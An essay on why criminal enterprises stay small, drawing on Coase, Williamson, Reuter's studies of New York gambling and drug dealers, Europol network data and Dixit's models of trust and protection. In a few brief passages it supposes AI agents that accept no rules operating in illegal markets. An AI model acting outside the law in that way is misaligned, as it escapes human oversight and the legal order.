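# Why criminal enterprises stay small, and whether the same limits would hold for AI agents

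## What the law does for an ordinary firm

An illegal enterprise is a person or group that makes a living from a business of repeatedly selling or taking something the law forbids. Examples include heroin wholesalers, bookmakers, loan sharks and smugglers. Economists and criminologists have long argued that such enterprises stay smaller than lawful firms and don't last as long. The economist Peter Reuter set out the argument at length in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, an essay published by the National Institute of Justice in 1985, after his study of gambling and loansharking in New York. He argued that when a government bans a product, the enterprises that go on selling it will be smaller than they would otherwise have been, not that every illegal enterprise must be tiny.

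The argument rests on a theory of the ordinary firm: why it exists at all, and why it stops growing.

### Why firms exist and what limits them

Large firms can produce more cheaply than small ones partly for physical reasons. A 10,000-gallon beer vat needs only about 4.6 times as much metal as a 1,000-gallon one, because volume grows with the cube of the vat's width and surface with the square. Economists call it an economy of scale when the cost of each unit falls as output rises. Advertising has the same advantage, since an advertisement that reaches ten million drinkers costs less than ten times as much as one that reaches a million.

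Economies of scale explain big breweries better than they explain big companies. In principle, ten small brewers could share one giant vat by contract and remain separate businesses, so economies of scale alone don't explain why brewers so often merge or hire one another.

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using the market is costly, and most later work builds on this explanation. Inside a firm, a worker usually changes departments because a manager gave an order, whereas in textbook economics prices steer labour and materials to where they are worth most. A buyer who uses the market has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Often the buyer also cannot know exactly what work will need doing next month, and so prefers an employment contract, under which the worker agrees to follow instructions within set limits.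 Coase wrote of "marketing costs", but the usual term now is transaction costs, meaning the cost of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking performance and enforcing the deal.

By the same reasoning, a firm takes in one more transaction as long as organising it inside costs less than buying it outside. If the *n*th transaction costs *c(n)* to organise inside, *c* rises with *n*, and buying it outside costs *m*, the firm stops growing where *c(n)* = *m*. Coase gave three reasons to expect such a limit: managers find each extra transaction harder to organise, they make more mistakes about where to put people and materials, and some of the people they need ask for more money to work in a large firm than in a small one. These problems get worse as transactions become more spread out or more varied. He expected the telephone and telegraph to enlarge firms by making distant branches easier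 to run, but added in a footnote that the telephone also makes it easier to deal with outsiders, so its net effect depends on whether the cost of organising inside or of buying outside falls further.

Coase's rule leaves open which transactions a firm will keep inside. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, answered with the idea of a specific asset, one that loses value if its owner has to put it to another use. A courier company can buy fuel from any supplier, but if a contractor builds a sorting machine that fits only that courier's parcels, neither side can easily replace the other. When circumstances change, either one can use that dependence to demand better terms. The greater this risk, the stronger the case for vertical integration, in which one enterprise does work it could leave to separate suppliers or distributors.

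Williamson argues that a single firm can't take over everything by buying its suppliers and stepping in only when that would help, because nobody can hold the new owner to a promise to leave them alone otherwise. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits, while the managers who used to own the machines take less care of them. He cites more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost theory by 2006, which reviewers found broadly supportive. He also concedes that transaction costs once had a bad name, because a clever writer can find one to explain anything after the fact. The same caution applies to crime, where it is very easy to attribute any odd arrangement to secrecy.

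Supervising workers also costs money. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that when a team produces something jointly, each member is tempted to slack. *Monitoring in Teams* (Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach, 2011) summarises their solution as a central agent who keeps whatever is left over after the others are paid, and therefore has a reason to monitor them. Monitoring gets more expensive as the group grows, and Reuter's essay for the National Institute of Justice treats this cost as more important than technology in the trades he studied. Illegal markets mostly sell services, or goods whose price consists largely of paying people to move them. Heroin's price, for example, could rise as much as a hundredfold between production and final sale.

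Alchian and Demsetz denied that an employer has any special authority. In a passage quoted in Essential Scholars' *Firms Exist to Solve Problems* (2023), they say an employer "can fire or sue", just as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer or take him to court. This view is probably too strong, as Coase would have said, but if it is even partly right, a criminal employer who cannot go to court lacks one of these two options.

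### Two firms with the same aircraft

A courier company and a marijuana smuggling firm could each have twelve people and two light aircraft, and fly cargo from one region to another for pay. Their planes, routes and flying skills could be identical, but they would differ in what the law does for them.

The law enforces a courier firm's contracts. If a customer refuses to pay, the firm will probably negotiate rather than sue, but both sides know that it could sue, and this limits how far either can push. Williamson takes this point from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who described a contract as a framework around which actual dealings vary, with the courts as a last resort. A smuggler cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay. How much this matters depends on the trade. Wholesale diamond dealers are free to write contracts, yet they are famous for settling deals worth hundreds of thousands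 of dollars by word of mouth.

The courier can also borrow against its planes. A bank lends the purchase price, and if the payments stop, a court will help the bank recover the plane. The courier can therefore fly the plane while it serves as collateral. A lender to the smuggler would have to hold the plane itself to be sure of getting it, and then the smuggler couldn't fly it. The smuggler also has no audited books to show the lender.

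If the courier company fails, its creditors cannot take the owners' houses. This is limited liability, the benefit of forming a company that most people would name first. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that it matters less than the protection of the company's assets from the owners' personal creditors. In their account, a firm is the common party to separate contracts with staff, suppliers and customers, so it needs somebody with authority to commit it and a pool of assets to back its promises. The law gives the company its own pool, on which the company's creditors have first claim.

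Suppose one of the courier's five owners runs up gambling debts. Without this rule, her creditors could go after her share of the planes, so a bank considering a loan to the courier would have to investigate the finances of all five owners and of every other business in which any of them held a stake. With the rule, the bank would only have to investigate the courier. If the courier is a business corporation, her creditors also cannot force a sale of the planes, and can at most take over her shares. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this protection from the owners' creditors is the one basic feature of a firm that private contracts could not feasibly reproduce. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) later named it "entity shielding", and *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks, 2016) describes the general approach as the dominant view among business-law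 scholars.

Even a shopkeeper who never forms a company can make legally binding contracts, and the law lets anyone she fails to pay pursue everything she owns. A smuggler cannot make promises that the law will enforce. Hansmann and Kraakman mention other things that make a promise believable, such as the threat of a damaged reputation or lost future business, but call them poor substitutes, especially for a firm with many changing owners. The smuggler has little besides these and violence to rely on.

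Because the courier company exists apart from its owners, it can outlive them. When the founder retires, she can sell it as a going concern, with title to the planes, the customer contracts and the name. A buyer of the smuggling firm gets only two planes and some introductions. The courier can also paint its name on the fuselage, advertise it, and sue an imitator. Reuter's essay for the National Institute of Justice points out that an illegal brand gives the police information and that rivals can counterfeit it without fear of a lawsuit.

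Finally, the law lets a firm hire openly. The courier advertises for a pilot, checks the applicants' licences, trains the one it picks, and tells her who the boss is. The smuggler would rather the pilot not know who the boss is. Marijuana importers in Reuter's account bought flights from independent operators instead of employing pilots, and one former pilot told the US Senate that he earned $30 a pound, or $60,000 for a small planeload. Much of that fee presumably compensated him for the risk rather than the flying. Buying flights was also risky for the importers, because drug agencies set up undercover air services and waited for importers to hire them.

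A smuggler gets none of these benefits from the law. The police may also seize his planes and arrest everybody involved at any moment. The lack of legal support and the threat of enforcement occur together in practice, so they are easy to confuse, but they are separate. A smuggler beyond the reach of any police force would still be unable to sue a customer, mortgage a plane or sell the business with a clean title.

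### Enterprise, market, network, protection, corporate crime

This comparison separates illegal enterprises from illegal markets, which the term "organised crime" often lumps together. The smuggling firm is an illegal enterprise. Importers like it sell to wholesalers in one illegal market, and retailers sell to smokers in another. Reuter similarly treats heroin importing and heroin retailing as separate markets. A market can be very large even when every enterprise in it is small.

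The importer, the independent pilot and the wholesaler form a criminal network. They deal with one another repeatedly, but nobody owns the whole, and none of them can give the others orders. A network differs from a firm in who gives orders and who keeps the profit. A police chart of telephone calls doesn't show either, so a network may look exactly like a firm on it.

A gang might charge a marijuana smuggler for the use of an airstrip and promise that nobody will steal the cargo. The gang is selling protection, meaning enforcement of deals and property by a private group for a fee, often backed by violence and often forced on the payer. It may never handle marijuana itself. Its fees are closer to a tax, but an observer who learns that every smuggler in the district pays them might conclude that the gang runs the marijuana trade. American official bodies had long claimed that single groups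 controlled illegal markets in many cities, but the New York study behind Reuter's essay found mostly small, competing enterprises.

Finally, suppose the courier company bribes an inspector to overlook a worn engine. This crime may be more dangerous than the smuggler's, but the company is still a legal business. Its bank still lends to it, its staff still have contracts, and a court will still enforce its invoices. Reuter mentions the indictment of most of the building inspectors in Brooklyn and Queens. A contractor who bribed them kept every legal service that a bookmaker had to do without.

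### Measuring size

"Small" can mean few people, low revenue or a short lifespan, and each is harder to determine for a criminal enterprise than for a lawful business.

To count the people in an enterprise, one must decide who belongs to it. The smuggler's has twelve people without the hired pilots and more with them. Reuter had the same problem with bookmakers' runners, who bring in bets on commission. He placed runners who work for several bookmakers outside the enterprise and those who work for only one on its margin. For a lawful firm, one can usually tell from the payroll who belongs.

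A criminal firm with few workers can have more revenue than one with many. At the rate the pilot described, a three-person importer that flew in a dozen loads a year would pay $720,000 for flights alone, enough to employ about seventy clerks at the $200 a week that a New York numbers bank (an illegal lottery) might pay in the mid-1970s. Revenue is also hard to define. A sports bookmaker who took $1 million in bets kept about $40,000 of it, shared that with agents, and after bad debts might clear $10,000 or less, so the size of the business depends on which figure one uses.

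Lifespan need not track either of the others. Reuter's figures suggest that one successful heroin import could double an importer's capital, so seven in a row would turn $10,000 into $1.28 million, and a single arrest could then end the business within its first year. A bookmaker with three helpers might go on for decades. A lawful company's lifespan can be measured from its incorporation to its dissolution, but an illegal enterprise has no such dates. If the boss goes to prison and a cousin carries on with the same customers, one researcher may record that the enterprise closed and a new one opened, while another records that it survived.

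Headcount is the measure of size most relevant to the argument about limits, because an enterprise must hire, watch and trust its people. An illegal enterprise can therefore be small by that measure and still have enormous revenue.

An AI agent that accepts no rules has more options than one that obeys the law, but it loses access to the courts, secured credit, a protected name and the separate legal existence that the courier company relies on. Would it face the same limits as the smuggler, or would automation remove some of them?

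## How small criminal enterprises are

For decades, American officials believed that illegal enterprises were large. In the early 1950s a Senate committee chaired by Estes Kefauver concluded that the Mafia, which it described as a national organisation of Italian-American gangs, had a monopoly on illegal gambling. A presidential commission agreed in 1967, writing that in large cities with organised criminal groups, "very few of the gambling operators are independent of a large organization".

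Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein tested this belief in the National Institute of Justice's *Illegal Gambling in New York* (1982). They first examined how the Kefauver committee had reached its conclusion. Its staff had interviewed local officials about who ran gambling in their towns and prepared them to testify. Nobody had checked their claims or worked out a gambling syndicate's costs and profits. When the committee reported that gangs had become larger and more powerful, it cited "off the record but convincing statements" by anonymous informants.

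### Gambling and loansharking in New York

Reuter and Rubinstein studied gambling and loansharking in New York in the mid-1970s, using police files, interviews with informants and the financial records of gambling operations. They looked closely at sports bookmaking and at numbers, the illegal lottery, in which collectors take bets and pass them through middlemen called controllers to a bank that pays the winners. Their data on loansharking were less complete.

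In large parts of all three markets, anyone could set up in business without being threatened or denied what they needed to start. If one group had controlled these markets, newcomers should have met one of those obstacles, and sellers should have been able to agree on prices. Some sports bookmakers did form a cartel to fix prices, but Reuter recalled in his later essay for the National Institute of Justice that it failed badly because its members couldn't identify and coerce all the other bookmakers their customers could turn to.

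The numbers banks had little power even over their own staff. Clerks and managers cheated them, and controllers were slow to hand over what they owed. Bettors crowded onto the same popular numbers, so one unlucky draw could cost a bank a great deal, and banks had trouble passing the excess bets on to others. Few banks had a territory to themselves, so they had little bargaining power with collectors. Bookmakers had thin margins and often had long-running money troubles, partly because their runners kept switching bookmakers. Many Mafia members took part in numbers, but they didn't control entry or prices. In bookmaking they were mainly bettors and lenders, and bookmakers also borrowed from many other people.

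Reuter and Rubinstein also described the enterprises as often short-lived. This finding is less precise than those on entry and prices, because a bookmaker can be in debt for years without closing.

The most persuasive support comes from secret recordings. Between 1961 and 1964 a hidden government microphone recorded Angelo DeCarlo, a major figure in the New Jersey Mafia who was heavily involved in numbers. The transcripts show that his banks were often in serious financial difficulty, made modest profits and had no monopoly even in the areas where they operated. Alan Block, who went through prosecutors' files from the 1930s, found that the gangster Dutch Schultz had moved into numbers but could not change its basic terms, which favoured the lower-level agents.

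Evidence from some other cities points the other way. After years of fieldwork in Seattle in the 1960s, William Chambliss described an alliance of police, politicians and criminals that controlled several illegal activities there, chiefly casino gambling. Reuter himself accepted the Kefauver committee's account of Miami, where one group controlled bookmaking through corruption and a monopoly of the wire service that bookmakers depended on. He also gave reasons to think New York was untypical. It was the country's most populous metropolitan area, and each of its five boroughs had its own district attorney, which made protection from the law harder to buy. It also had five Mafia families, when no other major city seemed to have more than one. He argued that enterprises should stay small in other cities too, but he based this on the economic effects of illegality rather than on evidence from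 a second city.

### Drug dealers without an organisation

Numbers sellers faced light penalties and earned modest profits, so they may be a poor guide to trades with more at stake. Wholesale drug dealing is a harder test of whether criminal enterprises stay small. In the 1980s federal agencies focused on breaking up drug organisations, on the theory that lasting hierarchies of specialists distributed drugs most cheaply. Reuter and Haaga (1988) interviewed men in federal prison who had sold cocaine by the kilogram or marijuana by the hundred kilograms to find out whether such hierarchies were typical, and reported the results in *The Organization of High Level Drug Markets*.

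Reuter and Haaga approached 94 inmates in five prisons, and 40 agreed to talk. The participation rate ranged from 76 percent at Fort Worth to 8 percent at Danbury. Some inmates distrusted the government, and some asked their lawyers, none of whom advised taking part. Conditions in these minimum-security prisons were also comfortable enough that the inmates were, in the researchers' words, "insufficiently bored". For most of those who talked, the researchers could compare the interview with the report prepared for the sentencing judge. The accounts conflicted in only two or three cases, and most of the experienced dealers described more crimes than the report contained.

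Very little kept newcomers out. Most of the men had reached the upper levels of the trade without a long apprenticeship or much capital, partly because suppliers routinely let buyers pay for one delivery when they collected the next. They did not need an organisation either. Except in smuggling, a high-level dealer was essentially a broker who bought from some people and sold to others, and he could earn a large income for several years with no staff. He might deal with the same supplier for a long time, but rarely exclusively. Reuter and Haaga accepted that large organisations existed, but argued that individuals could do business successfully in the same markets.

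One of their results doesn't fit this picture. A heroin addict with few apparent skills gave a credible account of earning perhaps $300,000 a year as a cautious cocaine dealer. If entry was easy and the risks were modest, competition should have driven such incomes down. The researchers suggested that the market was still adjusting to rapid growth, but they called this extremely speculative. Alternatively, some barrier, such as knowing the right people, may have been harder to overcome than it seemed to the men already in the business.

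### 731 networks and 400,000 members

A recent European count seems to show that criminal enterprises are large. Europol's *Decoding the EU’s most threatening criminal networks* (2026) lists 731 networks with more than 400,000 members in total. That is about 550 members per network, which would make the average network larger than most lawful companies.

The average is misleading, because Europol also reports that most of the networks have no more than 50 members. If all 731 had 50, they would have fewer than 37,000 members in total, so more than nine in ten members must belong to the minority of larger networks. Europol attributes the high total mainly to a few very large networks involved in cyber-attacks and online fraud.

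A comparison with 2024 shows how much a few large networks can affect the figures. Europol's first list had 821 networks and almost 80,000 members, so the total membership has since grown fivefold while the number of networks has fallen. Europol's 2024 report excluded every network with 1,000 or more members as an outlier, which gave a total of just over 25,000 members, or roughly thirty per network. The typical European criminal network has thirty members or several hundred, depending on how the largest networks are treated.

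Even the figure of thirty depends on who counts as a member. Europol describes networks made up of semi-autonomous cells that hand over key tasks to outside specialists, some of whom work for several networks at once. A money launderer with five client networks might count as a member of all of them or of none. Europol clearly draws some boundary, since its list includes the network behind Kidflix, a dark-web site for child sexual abuse videos, and it evidently didn't count the site's 1.8 million registered users as members. But it concedes that the line between membership, cooperation and service is blurred, and it questions whether defining criminal networks is useful or even possible.

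Some large criminal groups are more tightly organised than a loose network, though. Europol classes 64 percent of the networks as hierarchical, with clear leaders and defined roles, and more than a third don't cooperate with other networks at all. One fraud operation was a large firm by almost any definition, with about 450 employees in several call centres in Albania. They worked in specialised teams under team leaders and senior managers, and persuaded people across Europe and beyond to put money into fake investments. The operation took at least €50 million before police closed it in 2026.

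### Lawful companies as cover

Europol also reports that 85 percent of the networks use companies or other lawful businesses. Most often a network sets up its own company or gains control of an existing one through its managers. Others only recruit or threaten an ordinary employee, or exploit a company without anyone there knowing, so the share of networks that own a business is lower than 85 percent.

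In one tax fraud, the suspects allegedly set up companies in 15 EU countries and sold €1.48 billion of electronic goods online. Customers paid VAT, the sellers failed to pass it on, and other companies then claimed refunds. This cost the public an estimated €297 million. A drug network can use a haulage company to move cocaine and to explain the network's income.

Few of the networks on Europol's list therefore fit the sharp contrast between a smuggler and a courier company. A trafficker who owns a haulage company has the same legal support for his freight business as a courier company, but he can't sue anyone over the cocaine. Lawful companies also make a network's size harder to measure, because some drivers may know they are carrying cocaine and others may not.

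### Which networks last

By the end of 2025, Europol still considered only 198 of the 821 criminal networks on its first list to be among the most threatening, and it had added 533 others. At first glance, three-quarters of the original networks had disappeared in about two years.

A network can leave Europol's list without having dissolved, because Europol counted a network as gone if a country sent no update on it. Each country decides how many networks to report and by what criteria, and some countries may have become stricter. Police may also stop watching a network after arrests and convictions, so what is left of it can carry on unnoticed or move elsewhere. Other networks may have split up, merged or become less dangerous.

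Most of the 533 networks added to the list aren't new either. Nearly 80 percent of the current networks have been active for at least three years, which leaves roughly 150 younger ones. Even if all of those were additions, about 380 of the 533 must have existed before Europol published its first list. Police had either not reported them or not thought them threatening enough.

Europol compared the networks that stayed with those that left. The ones that stayed were larger, more often hierarchical and mafia-like, and more likely to bribe officials and use lawful companies. Many had been active for decades. Those that left were more often loose groups with a narrower geographical reach. If each added member raises the risk of arrest, as the economic argument holds, the larger networks should have dropped out faster, but the opposite happened.

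This doesn't refute the argument, because a network that was already large and decades old in 2024 had survived what destroyed its contemporaries. Police may also keep a famous mafia on the list because of its reputation. But the result does suggest that some networks have found effective ways to reduce the risks of size.

A list like this, made at one moment, also exaggerates how long criminal enterprises typically last. An enterprise that lasts ten years is ten times as likely to be in business on the day of the count as one that lasts a single year. A third of the current networks have lasted ten years or more, but the share of new enterprises that will last that long is probably smaller.

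### Who gets caught

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the police or from people they caught. The core of the New York material came through the police and prosecutors, Reuter and Haaga interviewed prisoners, and national police forces supply Europol's list. The enterprises that escape notice could be larger or smaller than the ones researchers have seen, so the evidence could understate or overstate how big criminal enterprises are.

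Some biases make criminal enterprises look smaller than they are. Reuter and Haaga found that a dealer's first big deal was probably his riskiest, so prisons hold many beginners, and beginners were also more willing to be interviewed. They interviewed only in minimum-security prisons, which held few men with violent records, and offered no interviews in Spanish. Both choices may have excluded members of larger smuggling organisations. An enterprise that successfully bribes the police may also never appear in police files.

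Other biases make enterprises look larger than they are. Europol asks for the most threatening networks, and a three-person burglary crew is unlikely to qualify. Police generally offer lenient treatment to minor figures who inform on more important ones, so investigations move towards the top of whatever organisation exists. Someone who deals alone to four regular customers gives police much less to find.

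The choice of which trades to study also matters, because the open ones may not have the largest enterprises. Police in New York knew more about gambling than about any other racket because it was relatively open and routine, which also made it easier for researchers to study. Reuter, in *Connecting Drug Policy and Research on Drug Markets*, notes that researchers know a good deal about who retails drugs in a few American cities, and how large and stable the retailers' organisations are, but have studied high-level trafficking much less.

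## Agreements that no court will enforce

The suppliers who gave credit to the drug dealers in Reuter and Haaga's study could not sue a buyer who disappeared with a load. They kept offering credit anyway, so most buyers probably paid.

The simplest explanation is that the buyer wanted the next load. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when both sides keep it because they would lose more if the relationship ended than they would gain by cheating. Avinash Dixit (2009) likens this to an "efficiency wage", pay above the going rate that gives a worker something to lose by misbehaving.

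### What the next deal is worth

Suppose a wholesaler buys from the same supplier every month, and each deal is worth 10 to him. If he takes a load and never pays, he gets 30, but the supplier never deals with him again and he earns nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight he puts on the next round, so that with δ = 0.9 a payment of 10 next month is worth 9 to him today. If he always pays, he gets 10 now, 10δ next month, 10δ² the month after, and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). He therefore does better by paying as long as

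10/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, or δ ≥ 2/3.

If the weight is lower than that, the supplier can work out that the wholesaler will cheat, and won't hand over the load.

Most people in lawful business would pass this test easily. The wholesaler may be just as patient, with a weight of 0.95, but he also has to allow for arrest. If there is a 20 percent chance each month that an arrest will end the relationship, the weight falls to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the deal still holds. If the chance is 35 percent, the weight is 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62, and the deal fails. It starts to fail at just under 30 percent. In his lecture slides *Economic Governance 2*, Dixit (2007) makes the same adjustment by including a trader's chance of survival in the discount rate.

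The arrest of either partner ends the relationship, so the wholesaler has to consider the supplier's risk as well as his own. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of being arrested within the month, the chance that both stay free is only 64 percent. The weight falls to about 0.61 and the deal fails, although it would have survived either man's risk alone. The police can also spoil a deal without arresting either partner, because the deal depends on how likely the partners think an arrest is.

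The same arithmetic limits how fast an illegal business can grow. At a weight of 0.76, the wholesaler's future deals are worth about 32 to him. Cheating on a usual load would bring him an extra 20, so he pays. Cheating on a single load twice that size would bring him an extra 40, so he wouldn't pay. The largest one-off load the supplier can safely trust him with is about 1.6 times the usual one. An illegal supplier has to build up gradually, so that the value of future deals grows along with the temptation to cheat, because he can't rely on a court to enforce a contract for ten times the usual amount, as a lawful supplier can.

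These numbers are invented, and real dealers can only guess at their chances of arrest. The result depends most, though, on the assumption that a cheat earns nothing afterwards. Suppose he can find another supplier at once and make 8 a month instead of 10. He then needs a weight of about 0.91 to stay honest, and even the deal with a 20 percent arrest risk fails. Whether he stays honest therefore depends heavily on whether other suppliers would hear that he cheated.

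### Why reputation works in small groups

If every supplier in town hears that the wholesaler has cheated one of them and refuses to deal with him, he ends up with nothing. According to Dixit's 2009 article, this works only if the group is fairly stable, its members know who cheated, and they turn down profitable deals with him. The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Princeton's honour code obliges students to report cheating in examinations, yet in surveys more than 60 percent said they wouldn't turn in a friend.

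Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, modelled what happens to such a group as it grows. He placed traders around a circle, where distance can be geographic, economic or social. Two dealers from the same family are close together, and two who share no language or friends are far apart. In each of two periods, every trader meets a random partner, more often a near one than a distant one, though deals between distant traders can be worth more. Each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a trader gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. A victim spreads the news, which reaches his close neighbours more reliably than distant traders, and a cheat does worse in the second period if his new partner has heard about him.

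Traders in this model are honest with people nearby, because news of cheating will probably reach the people they expect to meet next. They cheat people beyond a certain distance. If the circle is small enough, everyone is within that distance, and the whole group can trade honestly without a court.

In the model, newcomers usually damage the existing honest relationships. Suppose the circle is as large as it can be while everyone stays honest, and a trader called O is only just willing to be honest with P, who is directly opposite him. Almost everyone near P would hear if O cheated him. Now add some newcomers on the far side of the circle, beyond P. Some of them won't hear from P, so O can still trade with them after cheating him. O now loses less by cheating P, so he does it. He will also cheat people slightly nearer than P, so the range of honest trade shrinks as the group grows. The newcomers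 also give O a reason to stay honest, because they offer valuable future deals that he might lose by cheating, but in Dixit's numerical calculations this effect was smaller for plausible values.

Dixit then let the group buy outside enforcement at a fixed cost for each stretch of the circle. Small groups don't need it, and a large enough group may find it worth the money. Groups in between do worst, because they are too big to rely on reputation and too small to pay for enforcement. A lawful trade can grow past this middle size and rely on the courts, but an illegal one can do so only if somebody sells enforcement privately.

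Some historical evidence fits the model. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in eleventh-century North Africa, wrote to one another about who had cheated. When new markets opened around the Mediterranean, they rarely hired agents who weren't Maghribis, although dealing with outsiders would have been very profitable if they could be trusted. Prisons are a closer parallel to criminal enterprises. *Covenants without the Sword?* (2016) compares prisons in several countries and argues that inmates can rely on ostracism only in small communities where everyone's reputation is known, and that larger populations do better with a central body that gathers information and punishes offenders.

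The ways around the size limit suit lawful traders better than criminals. *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit, 2004) describes how the diamond trade is divided into twenty bourses, each small enough to watch its own members. If a trader refuses to pay an arbitration award in one bourse, all the others display his name and photograph in their clubrooms. Heroin wholesalers could hardly do the same, because the police could use the notices to identify them.

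*Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* offers a more general objection to the idea that large, mixed groups can't trade on trust. It argues that social distance is partly a choice and that strangers can signal in advance that they mean to be honest, for instance by adopting the habits of the people they want to trade with. This may well work for smugglers too. But undercover police can learn the same habits, so a signal that helps smugglers trust strangers probably also lets in informers.

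### Kin, hostages and violence

Criminals often rely on relatives. Reuter's essay for the National Institute of Justice explains why this makes economic as well as sentimental sense. A nephew expects to keep his job for a long time, so he gives more weight to the future, and he would lose his standing in the family along with his wages if he betrayed his employer. An employer can also treat a trusted outsider as family, but Reuter thought that doing this with large numbers of employees would strain belief. The method therefore limits an enterprise to roughly the number of competent relatives and close friends its owner has. The owner may also have to keep a bad bookkeeper because she is a relative.

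A hostage can make a promise believable between people who aren't related. A buyer might leave his brother with the supplier until he pays for the load. A hostage covers only one debt at a time, somebody has to guard him, and keeping him may be a more serious crime than the original deal.

Evidence can serve the same purpose more cheaply. The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) that criminals can bind themselves to one another by sharing proof of their own crimes. If the supplier holds evidence whose release would cost the wholesaler 25, cheating is worth 5 to him instead of 30. He would then pay for the load even if he expected it to be his last. Sharing evidence works best between two people or within a small crew, because anyone who holds it could give it to a prosecutor. It also loses its force once the police have arrested the wholesaler for the same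 crime, because he no longer has much to lose.

Violence changes the calculation in much the same way, and the threat needn't be severe. The deal that failed at a 35 percent risk of arrest was worth about 26 to a wholesaler who kept to it and 30 to one who cheated. If he expects to be punished for cheating and counts that punishment as a loss of about 4, the two options are worth the same and the deal holds again.

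An employer who wants people to fear him has to build that reputation, and Reuter identified drawbacks beyond the expense of hiring toughs. Since a criminal employer punishes on suspicion, an honest employee risks a beating for something a colleague did, and will want higher pay for that risk. Police may also concentrate on a gang known for violence. Even men with fearsome reputations sometimes held back. Angelo DeCarlo, the New Jersey mafioso whom the government recorded in the 1960s, strongly suspected that the manager of one of his numbers banks was cheating him. He tried repeatedly to check, but never punished the man.

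Violence can protect a particular deal without giving anyone control of a market. Reuter argued that a gang can drive out competitors by force only if it knows where and when to find them, and sellers in most illegal markets don't keep to a regular place or time.

### Protection as a business

A dealer who has two or three disputes a year doesn't need a full-time enforcer and can share one with other dealers. A Sicilian cattle rancher told Gambetta that he and the butcher who bought his animals each knew the other wanted to cheat, so both paid a commission to a local mafioso, whom the rancher called Peppe (interview retold in Dixit 2009). The rancher and the butcher might never trade with each other again, but both expected to need Peppe again.

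Peppe can sell two services. He can keep track of who has cheated and warn his customers, much like a credit-rating agency, or he can punish anyone who cheats a customer. Either way, the customers need a reason to believe that Peppe is honest. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit 2003) analyses when this kind of private enforcement can work, and Dixit's 2009 article gives a simple version that fits the wholesaler's numbers.

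Cheating earns a trader 20 more than dealing honestly, so he would pay Peppe a bribe of up to 20 to ignore it. If Peppe accepts, he loses the betrayed customer's fees from then on. Peppe discounts the future at the rate *r* = 1/δ − 1, so a fee of *F* in every later round is worth *F*/*r* to him today, and he stays honest only if *F* is at least 20*r*. But the fee must also leave customers enough profit to make honesty worthwhile. If Peppe sells only information, a customer will stay honest as long as the fee is no more than 10 − 20*r*. If Peppe punishes cheats severely enough to make cheating unprofitable, he can charge up to the whole 10.

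The table assumes that Peppe and his customers put the same weight on the next round.

| Weight on the next round | Lowest fee that keeps Peppe honest | Highest workable fee for information | Highest workable fee for enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.76 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 0.62 | about 12 | none | 10 |

At a weight of 0.85, both services can work. At 0.76, which was enough to sustain a deal between regular partners, Peppe can't earn a living honestly by selling information, and only punishment leaves room for a fee. At 0.62, no fee works for either service, because Peppe would rather take the bribe.

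An enforcer is therefore useful only if he expects to keep his position for a long time. Dixit makes this point about rival mafias: the more likely Peppe is to die in a fight over his position, the less anyone can trust him. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that only the betrayed customer leaves. If the other customers hear about the bribe, Peppe loses more by taking it, and a lower fee would keep him honest.

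A protector can serve far more people than any of his customers employs, because he doesn't have to watch their work or supply their goods, and the threat of punishment is often enough. Protection is the only substitute for a court here that clearly works at a large scale, but it is expensive. In Dixit's model, an enforcer can charge more than the honesty he provides is worth. Traders might prefer that nobody paid him, even if they then risked being cheated, but a trader who refuses while everyone else pays gets no business.

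Property owners who hire protection can also become trapped by it. Gambetta wrote that protectors "invariably overstay their welcome". In nineteenth-century Sicily, landowners plagued by bandits hired the toughest of them as guards, and in Dixit's account these guards gradually formed the Mafia. Thieves preferred to rob unguarded estates, so each landowner who paid for guards made the others more likely to pay too.

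In *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1971), Thomas Schelling argued that the central business was probably extortion from people who were themselves breaking the law. A bookmaker has to be easy for customers to find, so a gang can find him too, and he can't complain to the police. On this view, he pays mostly so that the collector will leave him alone. Schelling and Gambetta differ on whether people would keep paying if the collector stopped being a threat. The rancher probably would, because he would still need someone to deal with the butcher, but a bookmaker who pays his winners promptly might not.

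James Buchanan argued in *A Defense of Organized Crime?* (1973) that society might welcome a monopoly in heroin, because a monopolist sells less at a higher price. The same effect is a reason to object to a monopoly in bread. His argument requires a gang that controls the supply, and Reuter and Rubinstein found no such gang in New York's gambling markets.

### Escrow between anonymous criminals

Online criminal markets offer Peppe's service to strangers who never meet. On a darknet market, a site that people reach through anonymity software and use mostly to trade drugs, buyers rate sellers, which gives later buyers information about them. The operator usually also offers escrow, holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive and deciding who gets it in a dispute. The US Justice Department estimated that Hydra, a Russian-language market that German police closed in 2022, had received about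 $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency since 2015.

Escrow stops the seller from running off with the money, but the operator still can. Suppose a market handles $10 million of trade a week, charges a 4 percent commission and holds two weeks' payments in escrow. The operator can earn $400,000 a week or leave with $20 million. By the wholesaler's formula, he needs to put a weight of at least 0.98 on the next week to stay honest. Even a perfectly patient operator would do better to leave if he thought the chance of arrest was more than 2 percent a week, or about 65 percent over a year. A decline in trade makes leaving more tempting, because the operator still holds last week's money when he can see that next week's commissions will be smaller. Growth doesn't have this effect, since the commissions and the escrow grow together.

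In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest darknet markets, disappeared with roughly $12 million of their users' bitcoin, according to estimates at the time. Users call this an exit scam. Some ransomware groups, which supply extortion software to independent attackers for a share of the ransom, have kept the whole payment. AI agents might use a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it on set conditions. That could remove the operator's temptation to steal, but the program can't check whether a parcel contains the drugs the buyer ordered.

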